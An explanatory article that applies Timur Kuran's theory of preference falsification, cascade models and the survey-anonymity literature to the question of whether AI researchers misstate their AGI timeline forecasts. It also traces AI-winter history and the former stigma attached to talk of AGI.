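# Preference falsification in AI researchers' statements about AGI timelines

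## AGI forecasts and the settings in which researchers state them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do most paid mental work at least as well as people do. An AGI timeline is a person's forecast of when such AI will arrive, given as a date or as probabilities across dates. AI researchers state their timelines in anonymous surveys, confidential interviews, lunch conversations, newspapers and company documents, and the forecasts often differ between settings.

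One possible reason a researcher gives different AGI dates in different settings is preference falsification, the economist Timur Kuran's term for misstating one's private view in public because of the social reward or punishment one expects. On this explanation, some researchers give the public a date they do not believe. But quite often both dates are honest, and anyone who attributes the gap to social pressure has to rule that out first.

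### One forecast, several honest dates

Take an invented researcher, Ines, who at the end of 2026 holds these beliefs:

| AGI has arrived by the end of | Ines's probability |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% |
| 2028 | 10% |
| 2029 | 19% |
| 2030 | 27% |
| 2034 | 50% |
| 2045 | 75% |
| 2070 | 90% |

The remaining 10% covers everything after 2070, including never. She gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2034, her median forecast. Her mode, the single most probable year, is 2029, although she gives that year only 9%. She can tell one journalist that AGI could arrive as early as 2028 and another that it probably won't arrive by 2030. Both statements match her beliefs, but a reader who saw the two headlines would think they expressed opposing views.

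Real forecasts have the same lopsided shape. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's single most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

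According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the Washington Post compared the forecasters' old mode with Kokotajlo's newer median. His median did move later, from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026, but part of the reported change came from comparing two different statistics. The forecasters were not always precise about which statistic they meant either. Eli Lifland, another co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that they had tried to describe what was "most likely", and that one could debate whether this meant the median or the mode.

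"As early as" statements give the early end of a forecast distribution but omit its middle. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that powerful AI could be one to two years away or considerably further out. He saw a "decent chance" of the near date and a "very strong chance" of arrival within the next few years. Fortune (2026) reported that the essay argues such systems may arrive as soon as the next one to two years. That is accurate about the early end of his forecast, but a reader could easily mistake it for the median.

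Forecast dates also depend on how the milestone is defined. The research group AI Impacts, which runs the largest surveys of AI researchers, uses two definitions. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what machines could do, so both could be met while most firms still employed people. Respondents give very different dates for the two, although they are nearly the same on paper, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks.

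Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks, but does not need a body. Someone could consistently expect powerful AI in 2028 and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a decade later, because HLMI also includes physical tasks.

Forecasters who have the same capability in mind may still be predicting different events. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. In the report's example, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

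A group's "median forecast" can mean the median of its members' own median forecasts, or the year in which the average of their probability curves reaches 50%. AI Impacts uses the second method. It asks each respondent for three points on a probability curve, fits a smooth curve through them, and averages the curves across respondents. The two methods can give different years.

A forecaster may also hold two distributions, one from their own reasoning and one that gives weight to what other informed people think. A commenter in the online discussion of *Broad Timelines* said they usually state probabilities nearer to the first, to avoid a cascade in which everyone defers to everyone else. The commenter's median was later when they deferred to others. A colleague who heard only the later figure in conversation and then read the earlier one online might suspect the commenter of misrepresenting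 their views, even though the commenter had openly explained the difference.

### Who can trace a forecast, and what it can cost

Researchers risk least by being candid in an anonymous survey. Strictly, a survey is anonymous only if nobody, including the organisers, can link an answer to a person. Large surveys come close to this, but respondents cannot verify it. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts emailed researchers who had published at leading venues, offered them $50 through an outside payment service and released the answers in anonymised form. People who download the data cannot see who gave which answer, but respondents who answered an emailed invitation and collected a gift card still have to trust the organisers. Anonymity also has a drawback, because respondents face no more consequences for a careless answer than for a candid one.

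In a confidential interview or panel, the organisers know who the participants are and promise not to identify them. The panel behind Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) had reached its eighth wave of questions, and organisers can't return to the same people without knowing who they are. Participants' identities could leak, and even if they don't, people like to give answers that they expect the interviewer to approve of.

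Private talk among colleagues feels safe, and the public cannot trace it, but the listeners know who spoke and may later review the speaker's papers or decide on a promotion. A doctoral student might give 2029 as an AGI forecast in an anonymous survey but keep it from a supervisor. Private conversations and anonymous surveys are therefore poor substitutes for each other. Private talk also leaves almost no record, so anyone studying it has to rely on memory and hearsay.

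Anyone can read an attributed interview or essay for years after it appears, so the speaker faces the immediate reaction and, later, a comparison of the forecast with events. Ord notes in the Forethought essay that most people treat a named year as the moment when they may start complaining that the event hasn't happened, and that the disappointment can discredit the speaker's whole community. Forecasts that put the event too late are just as traceable. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), whose headline quotes an admission of error, reported to a defence readership that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year.

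Official company documents are the most public setting for AGI forecasts, and the hardest to treat as evidence of what any one person believes. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (2025) called this the only official AGI timeline from an AI company that its author knew of. It noted that most employees might not share the forecast. It also complained that "we expect" suggests a probability above one half, while the "could" in other company statements suggests less, and it proposed judging the prediction at the start of July 2027. People with different median forecasts can approve a date that none of them would give alone, without any of them hiding their own view.

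The law also puts pressure on companies that sell shares, because a company going public has to disclose potential risks to investors (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also listed its chief executive's reputation as a risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and warned of "heightened scrutiny" over its stance on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). None of these warnings gives a timeline. Lawyers also have good reason to list remote dangers, since leaving one out can lead to a lawsuit, so the filing is weak evidence of what anyone at Anthropic expects, or when.

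### Who might be hiding what

Whether a timeline counts as short or long depends on what others say at the time. According to the policy researcher Helen Toner, as cited in Forethought's essay, 10 to 20 years was a short timeline before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Many defenders of long timelines now give that same range. A researcher who has said "15 years" throughout would have been counted as having a short timeline then and a long one now.

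According to the preference-falsification hypothesis about AI, academics hide short timelines because an early date sounds like hype to their peers, while staff of AI companies hide long ones because their employer's valuation and their colleagues' sense of purpose depend on AGI coming soon. Both groups could also have the opposite incentives. Academics might hide long timelines if funders and students favour people who treat AGI as close, and company staff might hide short ones if an early date would alarm the public or bring in regulators.

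These stories imply opposite signs for the public-anonymous gap, the difference between a group's on-record forecasts and its anonymous ones. Academics' anonymous dates should be earlier than their public ones if they are hiding short timelines, and company staff's should be later if they are hiding long ones. But both groups could include people hiding short timelines and people hiding long ones. If ten academics each move their public date five years later and ten others each move theirs five years earlier, the average gap is zero even though all twenty misreported their forecasts.

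Ines's private median for AGI is 2034. If she tells a reporter that it is 2050 because her department would laugh at 2034, she is lying. An anonymous survey has a fair chance of revealing this, since it removes her reason to lie. Suppose instead that she has spent ten years among people who treat 2050 as the sensible answer, and has deceived herself into believing it without any new evidence. She will then write 2050 in the anonymous survey too, so her public and anonymous answers will match even though social pressure has moved her date by 16 years.

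She might also decline the interview. That involves no false statement, but it keeps her 2034 forecast out of the public record and makes the field look more united than it is. Or she could say only that AGI probably won't arrive by 2030, which she believes, and let the reporter infer the rest. If she chooses that statement because her peers will like it, she is close to preference falsification even though it is true.

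Researchers can sincerely disagree about timelines without any pressure to misstate their views. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. An academic who says 2050 and a company engineer who says 2029 may both be reporting what they think. Comparing one group's public statements with another's therefore cannot reveal falsification. Detecting it requires comparing what the same people, or at least the same kind of people, say in different settings.

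People who rely on AGI forecasts have little to check them against, because the forecasters have no track record on AGI itself. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2025) describe researchers' predictions as one important source of evidence for decision-makers, but caution that they are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Timelines influence decisions. Sarma and colleagues cite wargames from 2024 in which participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

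A government that listens mainly to universities will prepare too late if academics hide short timelines, and investors and ministers who listen mainly to companies will rush if company staff hide long ones. If both are true, the two groups disagree much less in private than in public. A minister who sees public forecasts twenty years apart may then decide that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and do nothing.

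## How social pressure changes what people say they believe

Kuran developed his theory to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everyone, including the people who lead them. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, the CIA judged the Shah's position to be very secure. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) argued that such governments look safe because people who dislike them hide it for as long as the opposition seems weak. In one of Kuran's cases, Ayatollah Khomeini kept telling the public that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would put the revolt down. The hypothesis attributes the same pattern to AI company staff, whose public dates would be earlier than their private ones. Khomeini's public forecast turned out to be accurate, so an insincere forecast can still be right.

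### What a person gains and loses by speaking

In Kuran's model, each person has a private preference x between 0 (the government's programme) and 1 (the opposition's), and declares a public preference y. He defines the private preference as the position the person would take in a secret ballot. The person declares whichever y gives the highest payoff:

V(y) = R(y) + N(y | x)

R is the reputational utility a person gains or loses by declaring the preference y. It grows with the number of people on the same side, because supporters give each other company and a sense of importance. N is the utility of integrity, which shrinks as y moves away from the person's private preference x. Preference falsification occurs when the reputational gain from a false declaration outweighs the loss of integrity.

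The equation has no term for how much the person wants either side to win. Kuran left it out because one ordinary citizen's declaration hardly affects the result. His 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, includes it. According to The New Republic's review, also titled *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the book's framework has three parts: intrinsic utility (what the options are worth to the person), reputational utility and expressive utility. Expressive utility is a new name for the equation's integrity term.

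As an invented example, suppose each side gives its supporters 10 points multiplied by its share of the population, and integrity is worth up to 6 points, depending on how close the declaration is to the private preference. Someone who fully favours the opposition (x = 1) will declare for it once they expect more than 20% of people to do so. The threshold is 44% for someone who leans towards the opposition (x = 0.6) and 68% for someone who mostly likes the government (x = 0.2). Above 68%, this last person falsifies their preference by declaring for the opposition.

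Without the integrity term, all three would switch at 50%. Kuran's main disagreement with the economist Gordon Tullock was over this term, which Tullock's earlier theory of revolution lacked. Tullock's theory cannot explain why some of the Shah's supporters held out, at great personal risk, even after he fell.

### How one threshold can decide how many people speak

A person's threshold is the share of others who must have switched before that person will. In Kuran's best-known example, each of ten people will speak against the government once a certain percentage of the group is already doing so. The two groups below differ only in the second person's threshold.

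| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group's thresholds (%) | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| Second group's thresholds (%) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |

In the first group, person 1 speaks regardless of what others do, which brings the share of speakers to 10%. Everyone else needs at least 20%, so nobody joins. In the second group, 10% is enough for person 2. That brings the share to 20%, which is enough for person 3, and so on up to person 9. Person 10 needs 100% and stays silent. One person speaks in the first group and nine in the second, although the average threshold is 47% in the first and 46% in the second.

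A much larger change can have no effect. Suppose the thresholds of persons 4 to 10 in the first group all fall to 20%. The average threshold falls to 18%, but person 1 still speaks alone because nobody is willing to speak second.

The result also depends on whether the share includes the person who is deciding, as it does in *COU 4*, a University of Rochester course exercise on Kuran's model. Under that rule, Person 2 in the first group would be indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so the same ten people could end up with one speaker or with nine or ten.

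Kuran's 1989 paper describes a similar case on a larger scale. A fifth of the population privately favours the opposition without reservation, yet nobody declares for it, because each person expects to be alone. If people came to expect the opposition to have a little over 15% support, everyone would eventually declare for it. Kuran adds that exposing how common falsification is could raise expectations this much.

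In AI, the equivalent of opposing the government is saying publicly that AGI will probably arrive within ten years. If one member of a ten-person department says so, the number who believe it could be one or nine, and counting public statements won't show which.

The model can explain too much after the fact, because nobody observes thresholds directly and some set of them would fit almost any sudden change of opinion, or the lack of one. Lustick and Miodownik's *When do institutions suddenly collapse?* uses agent-based simulations, in which many simulated people follow fixed rules, to study when Kuran's model produces cascades. Simulations can show what would follow from given thresholds, but not which thresholds a real group has.

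Asking people later what they used to think doesn't help much either. People who join a movement late tend to present themselves as long-standing members, according to Shelli Gimelstein's summary of Kuran's work, reproduced in *Ronald Reagan tells a joke about buying a car* (Utopia, You Are Standing in It). Researchers who now say they always expected AGI by the 2030s may be doing the same.

### From preferences to dated forecasts

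Kuran's book uses a separate term, knowledge falsification, for misrepresenting what one knows under social pressure. In his account, people usually do this to support a falsified preference. Someone who pretends to like a policy, for example, also has to hide the facts that make them doubt it. Strictly speaking, a researcher who misstates an AGI date under social pressure is falsifying knowledge, because a forecast can be mistaken in a way a preference can't. But listeners often treat a date as a sign of the speaker's values. To some, "2029" sounds like a sales pitch or a doomsday warning and "2060" sounds complacent, so giving a date can draw much the same approval or disapproval as stating a political opinion.

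Kuran could leave the outcome out of his analysis because one citizen has so little influence over it. A doctoral student's forecast has similarly little influence, but a chief executive's probably has more. Someone whose forecasts reach government ministers might give an earlier date for AGI than they believe to get safety rules passed, or a later one to keep regulators away. Such a speaker is trying to influence policy and may not care about anyone's approval, so social pressure would be the wrong explanation for the difference between their public and private dates.

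Citizens in Kuran's model have to choose a side, because he assumes that neither party rewards anyone who takes a position in between. Forecasters can instead shift their answers slightly. Ines, whose private median is 2034, can tell a reporter that it is 2037. Small distortions like this hardly feel like lying and are difficult to detect, so they may well be more common than outright reversals.

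Forecasters also have a reason to be candid that the citizens Kuran describes lack, because their predictions can be checked when the date arrives. This incentive is strong for someone who predicts AGI next year but weak for someone who predicts it in 2050, when most of the audience will have forgotten the prediction. Economists can compare the accuracy of named and anonymous forecasters of growth and inflation within a year or two, but researchers can't yet do this for AGI forecasts.

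### A simple formula for shading a date

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A speaker believes that AGI will arrive in year b, and the audience regards year n as the respectable answer. The speaker dislikes misstating the belief and also dislikes departing from the norm, and both costs grow with the square of the distance in years. The strength of the pressure, k, is the weight of the second cost relative to the first. The speaker reports the year r that makes the total cost as small as possible:

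(r − b)² + k(r − n)²

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives the report:

r = (b + kn) / (1 + k)

When k = 0, the speaker reports their actual belief. When k = 1, the report falls halfway between the belief and the norm, and as k grows, it approaches the norm. For example, an academic who expects AGI in 2032, in a field where the respectable answer is 2050, would say 2041 if k = 1.

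| Setting | Pressure k | Reported year | Years from the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the record | 1 | 2041 | 9 |
| Anonymous survey | 0.2 | 2035 | 3 |

The academic still feels some pressure in the survey because they can't be certain that nobody will trace the answer, and because habits of speech persist even when people are promised anonymity. The two answers therefore differ by only 6 years, although the public statement is distorted by 9. If the same norm applies in both settings and anonymity weakens it without removing it, the gap between the answers understates the distortion.

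The two answers are also not enough to infer the belief. An academic who believed AGI would arrive in 2035, answered the survey with complete honesty and faced a public pressure of two thirds would also report 2041 in public and 2035 in the survey. The true distortion would be 6 years.

A survey can also have its own norm. Suppose the same academic guesses that the organisers worry about AI and would approve of an early date, say 2030. With k still at 0.2, the survey answer is about 2031.7, slightly earlier than the academic's real belief, so the 9.3-year gap now overstates the distortion.

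For a company employee, social pressure would push the stated date earlier instead of later. An employee who believes AGI will arrive in 2042, but whose colleagues usually say 2030, would report 2040 anonymously and 2036 on the record. Compared with the academic, this employee privately expects AGI ten years later but publicly predicts it five years earlier. Pressure this strong would reverse the order of the two forecasts, but these numbers are invented and are not evidence that this has happened.

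The size of the distortion depends on whether forecasts are compared in calendar years or by the ratio of the times remaining. Moving a forecast from 2029 to 2034 seems a bigger change than moving one from 2060 to 2065. For the academic speaking at the end of 2026, the believed date is 6 years away and the norm is 24 years away. If the academic thinks in ratios, the halfway point is 12 years away, so the public report becomes 2038 instead of 2041. That is still later than the belief, but by 6 years instead of 9. An analyst who compares gaps between groups with very different timelines should probably check both scales.

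### What anonymity can remove

Social desirability bias is the tendency of survey respondents to give answers they expect others to approve of. The psychologist Delroy Paulhus divides it into impression management and self-deception. In impression management, the respondent knows the candid answer but deliberately gives a more acceptable one because of who might see it. In self-deception, the respondent has come to believe the acceptable answer and reports it honestly.

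Anonymity reduces impression management by removing the audience, but it can't undo self-deception, as in the version of Ines's story where she comes to believe 2050. In the formula, anonymity lowers k, while self-deception has already changed b. Suppose the academic would have believed 2029 after working somewhere with no settled view, but colleagues' influence has moved that belief to 2032. Neither the public-anonymous gap nor the 9 years of distortion includes those three years.

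Kuran defines a private preference in two ways, which can give different answers for the self-deceived academic. His 1989 paper defines it as what a person would say in a secret ballot, and treats it as fixed. His book defines it as what a person "would express in the absence of social pressures", as quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*. The academic would say 2032 in a secret ballot, and would still say it if the pressure disappeared today, but would have said 2029 if the pressure had never existed. Anonymous surveys can at best measure the secret-ballot answer.

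Social pressure can also change beliefs without any self-deception. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran (1991) refers to his argument that falsification distorts public discussion, which then changes what people privately want. The same could happen with beliefs about timelines. If social pressure keeps colleagues who expect early dates from sharing their reasons, a new doctoral student who is under no such pressure hears mainly the arguments for late dates and may sensibly and sincerely come to believe them.

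Researchers' actions, like their statements, can be a poor guide to what they believe. Kuran (1990), in *Private and Public Preferences*, points out that a person who joins a riot against the government shows that they would rather riot than not, but it doesn't follow that they want a new government. Likewise, an engineer who joins an AI company shows that they prefer that job to the alternatives, perhaps because they expect AGI by 2029 or perhaps because the pay is good. Conduct that nobody else sees, such as how someone saves for retirement, is somewhat better evidence, although many other things affect it too.

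### Reputational and informational cascades

In a cascade, each person follows those before them. The ten-person example is a reputational cascade, in which speaking becomes safer as more people speak, and nobody's private opinion has to change. In an informational cascade, people follow because they take others' statements as evidence, and their beliefs do change. Rasmusen, reviewing Kuran's book for an economics journal, gave the example of a group of diners in a Korean restaurant who let one person choose the dishes because they assume that person knows the food, not because they fear disapproval.

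Such cascades can lead careful people to the wrong answer. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive early or late, and each researcher has a private clue that is right two times in three. They announce their views in turn, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with their own clue. The first two researchers have clues that point to "late", and say so. The third has a clue that points to "early", but can infer from the others' statements that both of their clues point to "late". Together, the three clues favor "late" by two to one, so the third researcher says "late" and believes it with 67% probability.

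The fourth researcher learns nothing from the third's announcement, since the third would have said "late" with either clue. The fourth therefore also says "late" regardless of their own clue, and so does everyone after. Even if AGI is coming early, the first two clues have a one-in-nine chance of both being wrong. A hundred researchers could then honestly agree on "late" because of two bad clues.

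An anonymous survey distinguishes reputational from informational cascades quite well. Researchers in a reputational cascade drop the popular answer once nobody can identify them, while those in an informational cascade repeat it because they believe it. To recover the information lost in an informational cascade, the survey's organisers would have to ask what each person thought before hearing from colleagues, which few people can reconstruct accurately. Learning what colleagues privately think can end a reputational cascade, but ending an informational one requires new evidence about AI.

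One announcement can also set off both kinds of cascade at once. If a well-known professor announces a short timeline, colleagues learn that it is now safer to do the same and that a knowledgeable person finds the evidence convincing. When many of them then give earlier dates, some are revealing a view they had hidden, while others have changed their minds. Rasmusen complained that Kuran mentions informational cascades without fully linking them to his three kinds of utility. This gap matters for timelines because AI researchers have good reason to learn from each other.

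### Pluralistic ignorance

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most members privately think. In a 1991 article, Kuran traces the concept to the psychologist Floyd Allport, who described an "impression of universality" in 1924, and the term to Richard Schanck, who used it in a 1932 study of a small community. Kuran argues that East Europeans who hid their dislike of communist rule misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

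Suppose that in a department of 100 researchers, 60 privately think AGI will probably arrive by 2040, but most members guess that only 20 do. The 60 each believe they are in a small minority, so they have a reason to keep quiet, and their silence keeps the guess at 20. This can happen without anyone saying anything false, as long as the subject rarely comes up and the people who raise it have long timelines.

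Falsification can also occur without pluralistic ignorance, as when everyone knows the official view is a formality but repeats it anyway. Detecting pluralistic ignorance therefore requires asking respondents anonymously what they believe and what they think their colleagues will answer. A survey of natural-language-processing researchers has asked both questions about other contested topics. A wrong guess about colleagues doesn't by itself show that anyone misreported a belief.

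More public statements would not necessarily show more clearly what researchers believe. *Image versus Information* (Ali and Bénabou, 2020) analyses a model in which people contribute to a common good partly to look good. Making individuals' behaviour more visible leads more of them to contribute, but it also makes their combined behaviour a poorer guide to what the group really values. By the same logic, a profession that pressed every member to publish an AGI date might collect many more forecasts but learn less from each.

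Anonymous survey results can correct people's misjudgement of what others believe, if people see them. Communist Czechoslovakia had opinion polls, but according to Kuran's article, the official bulletin of results carried a warning to researchers not to share it even with friends. AI Impacts publishes its surveys, so anyone can look up what AI researchers say anonymously. If academics kept quiet about short timelines only because each thought they were alone in expecting them, publication should have made them more willing to speak. A large gap between anonymous and public statements that persisted for years after publication would point to some other cause, such as fear of particular colleagues or funders, unless hardly anyone had read the surveys or believed them.

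### What each version predicts

The table below gives the expected sign of the public-anonymous gap, which is the public date minus the anonymous date. A positive gap means the group names later dates in public. Except in the row about silence, the predictions assume that the same kinds of people answer in both settings.

Several explanations predict a gap in the same direction between what researchers say publicly and what they say privately. If academics with short timelines and company staff with long ones decline interviews, the gaps look the same as if both groups were lying. If there is no gap, researchers could be candid, deceiving themselves, or following one another in an informational cascade, or distortions in opposite directions could be cancelling out.

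The spread of answers can help with the last of these. If everyone in a group shifts their answers towards the same norm, the formula makes the spread of answers half the spread of beliefs when k = 1, and five-sixths of it when k = 0.2. If the group's beliefs have a standard deviation of 12 years, the standard deviation would be 6 years for its public statements and 10 years for its survey answers, even if the two averages were identical.

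| Version of the hypothesis | Academics | AI company staff |
|---|---|---|
| Academics hide short timelines and company staff hide long ones | Positive | Negative |
| Academics hide long timelines and company staff hide short ones | Negative | Positive |
| Both groups hide short timelines, to avoid causing alarm | Positive | Positive |
| Both groups hide long timelines, to attract money and recruits | Negative | Negative |
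| Academics with short timelines and staff with long ones stay silent in public, and nobody misreports | Positive | Negative |
| Each group contains people hiding short timelines and people hiding long ones | Either sign, or zero | Either sign, or zero |
| Self-deception only | Zero | Zero |
| Informational cascade only | Zero | Zero |

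## What academics risk by stating short or long timelines

Academics would have a reason to hide short timelines only if stating them harmed them more than stating long ones. Other academics review their papers, award their grants and decide whether to hire them, so a forecast that sounds foolish can do harm years before anyone knows whether it was right. AI researchers have mocked colleagues for expecting too much, but they have also shunned a critic for expecting too little, and funders have often rewarded optimism.

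### Failed forecasts and the AI winters

The field's founders openly predicted dates. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be designing better machines by 1978. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

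Many of their colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write about the subject. If so, the famous forecasts were earlier than the survey answers because optimists were more likely to publish, and everyone may have stated their beliefs honestly.

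Academics who talk to the press about timelines also risk being misquoted. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied having said it, and the article has enough other mistakes, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald", to make his denial plausible. Decades later people were still citing the quotation as an example of AI hype. An academic who saw this might sensibly refuse to discuss dates with reporters, whatever they believed.

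After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined includes only three made between 1971 and 1992. Some researchers worried openly about the field's reputation. Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had always been close to "the border of crackpottery". In 1984, when companies were pouring money into expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists), he moderated a panel of senior researchers who feared a collapse, which they called an "AI winter". He told colleagues to prevent it by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

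The historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that AI grants became harder to get after the AI boom collapsed, which hurt the prospects of graduate students and postdocs. Attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply from its 1986 peak and reached its low around 1999. The roboticist Rodney Brooks remarked that nobody talked about replicating all of human intelligence any more. People who began their careers in those years are now old enough to be senior professors, and they may have passed their caution on to their students.

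According to the histories that Muehlhauser read, most AI researchers had begun to realise by the mid-1970s how hard human-level AI would be. Their silence about early dates was therefore probably sincere caution rather than preference falsification.

Researchers may also have learned less about AGI dates from the AI winters than people assume. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh disputes the common story of a first winter in the 1970s. Membership of the main professional group for AI grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. He accepts that the winter of the late 1980s was real, but Muehlhauser concludes that the boom before it was mainly about commercial expert systems. Researchers lost funding then because products had disappointed their buyers, and hardly anyone had published a date for AGI.

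### When "AGI" was a dirty word

The best first-hand account of the stigma comes from Shane Legg, who suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for a colleague's book in the 2000s and co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. He told a reporter that talking about AGI in the early 2000s "put you on the lunatic fringe", and that even in 2010 DeepMind's founders met "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences". MIT Technology Review's *Are you feeling it?* also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that AGI used to be a dirty word, and Andrew Ng, who founded the research group Google Brain, as saying that he had thought the idea was loony.

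Legg also gave a date in a 2011 interview, when he put a 50% chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2028. According to TIME, most AI researchers dismissed this until about 2023, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected academics in the field. "Both of them thought I was pretty crazy having that prediction," Legg said. In 2023 both men changed their minds and predicted human-level AI within five to 20 years.

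These accounts are good evidence that an early date invited ridicule, but not that ridicule made anyone lie. Legg published his forecast and built a company around it. According to Legg, Hinton and Bengio rejected the forecast because they thought it was wrong, so any late dates they gave at the time were probably sincere. Ng's memory also fits what he said in public in 2015, when he compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

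Researchers who privately agreed with Legg but wanted a university job are the most likely to have falsified their views. The 2011 interview records what Legg thought, but nobody interviewed these researchers about it at the time, and hindsight may affect what they say now.

Much of the stigma had faded by 2020, when Legg said that AGI was "coming in from the cold". In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), an episode of his employer Google DeepMind's podcast, he guessed that "minimal AGI", meaning AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can, was about two years away, with a range of one to five years. The host referred to the "lunatic fringe" as a thing of the past.

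### Why researchers may understate what AI can do

Academics can also make AGI look further away without mentioning a date, by understating what existing systems can do. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) described this habit among researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. He accepted that hype was a serious problem but argued that attempts to avoid it often go too far.

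One of his examples is a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang. They added distracting sentences to the passages in a reading test, which fooled the best programs of the day but not human readers. On the harder version of the test, the best program they studied scored 39 out of 100. By 2019 a newer program scored 69, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems.

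Bowman also took a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed language models' behaviour. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018. The delay mattered because the models were improving quickly. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Someone who read widely in 2021 would have seen the successes of new models next to the failures of old ones, and could easily have concluded that the successes were illusory.

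Bowman notes that peer reviewers already look out for exaggerated claims of success, and he urges them to be equally strict about claims of failure. The same imbalance could affect forecasts. If a researcher writes in a grant application that she expects AGI in 2034, a reviewer may well ask her to justify the date, but the same reviewer may not notice that 2060 is a forecast at all.

Bowman calls another possible motive strategic underclaiming. Researchers who worry about the harm AI does today may be tempted to stress its limitations in the hope that companies will hold back from using it. He thinks this backfires, because a company that can see its system working will stop listening to people who say it can't. A researcher who did this would be deliberately misstating a belief, but the aim would be to influence companies, regardless of what colleagues thought.

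Most of Bowman's cases look more like careless citation than deceit. He had no data on what the authors privately believed, and he was writing about capabilities, not timelines. Still, understating capabilities could lead people who trust the literature to expect AGI later than they otherwise would. An anonymous survey would not detect this effect, because those people would sincerely believe the later date.

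### What happened to the sceptics

In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report arguing that the methods then popular in AI would not produce general intelligence. He later recalled that his colleagues in AI did not dare to be seen having lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, disagreed with Dreyfus but made a point of eating with him in public, because he thought the others were behaving unprofessionally.

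Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's report half a century later and judged its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct. He found that AI researchers had hardly responded to it, and had often misrepresented it when they did. Some historians describe Dreyfus as badly misinformed and think the field was right to ignore him, and even the more sympathetic ones say his tone didn't help.

The lunches are the most vivid example of social punishment on either side of the argument. If Dreyfus remembered them correctly, people were punished merely for sitting with a sceptic, and a young AI researcher with similar doubts would have had good reason to keep quiet. However, Dreyfus was an outsider who called the new field alchemy. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant in the 1956 meeting that launched AI, expressed some of the same doubts at a panel in 1961. He said that tasks such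 as language translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer from existing ones. An insider of his standing could evidently say this in public, at least politely.

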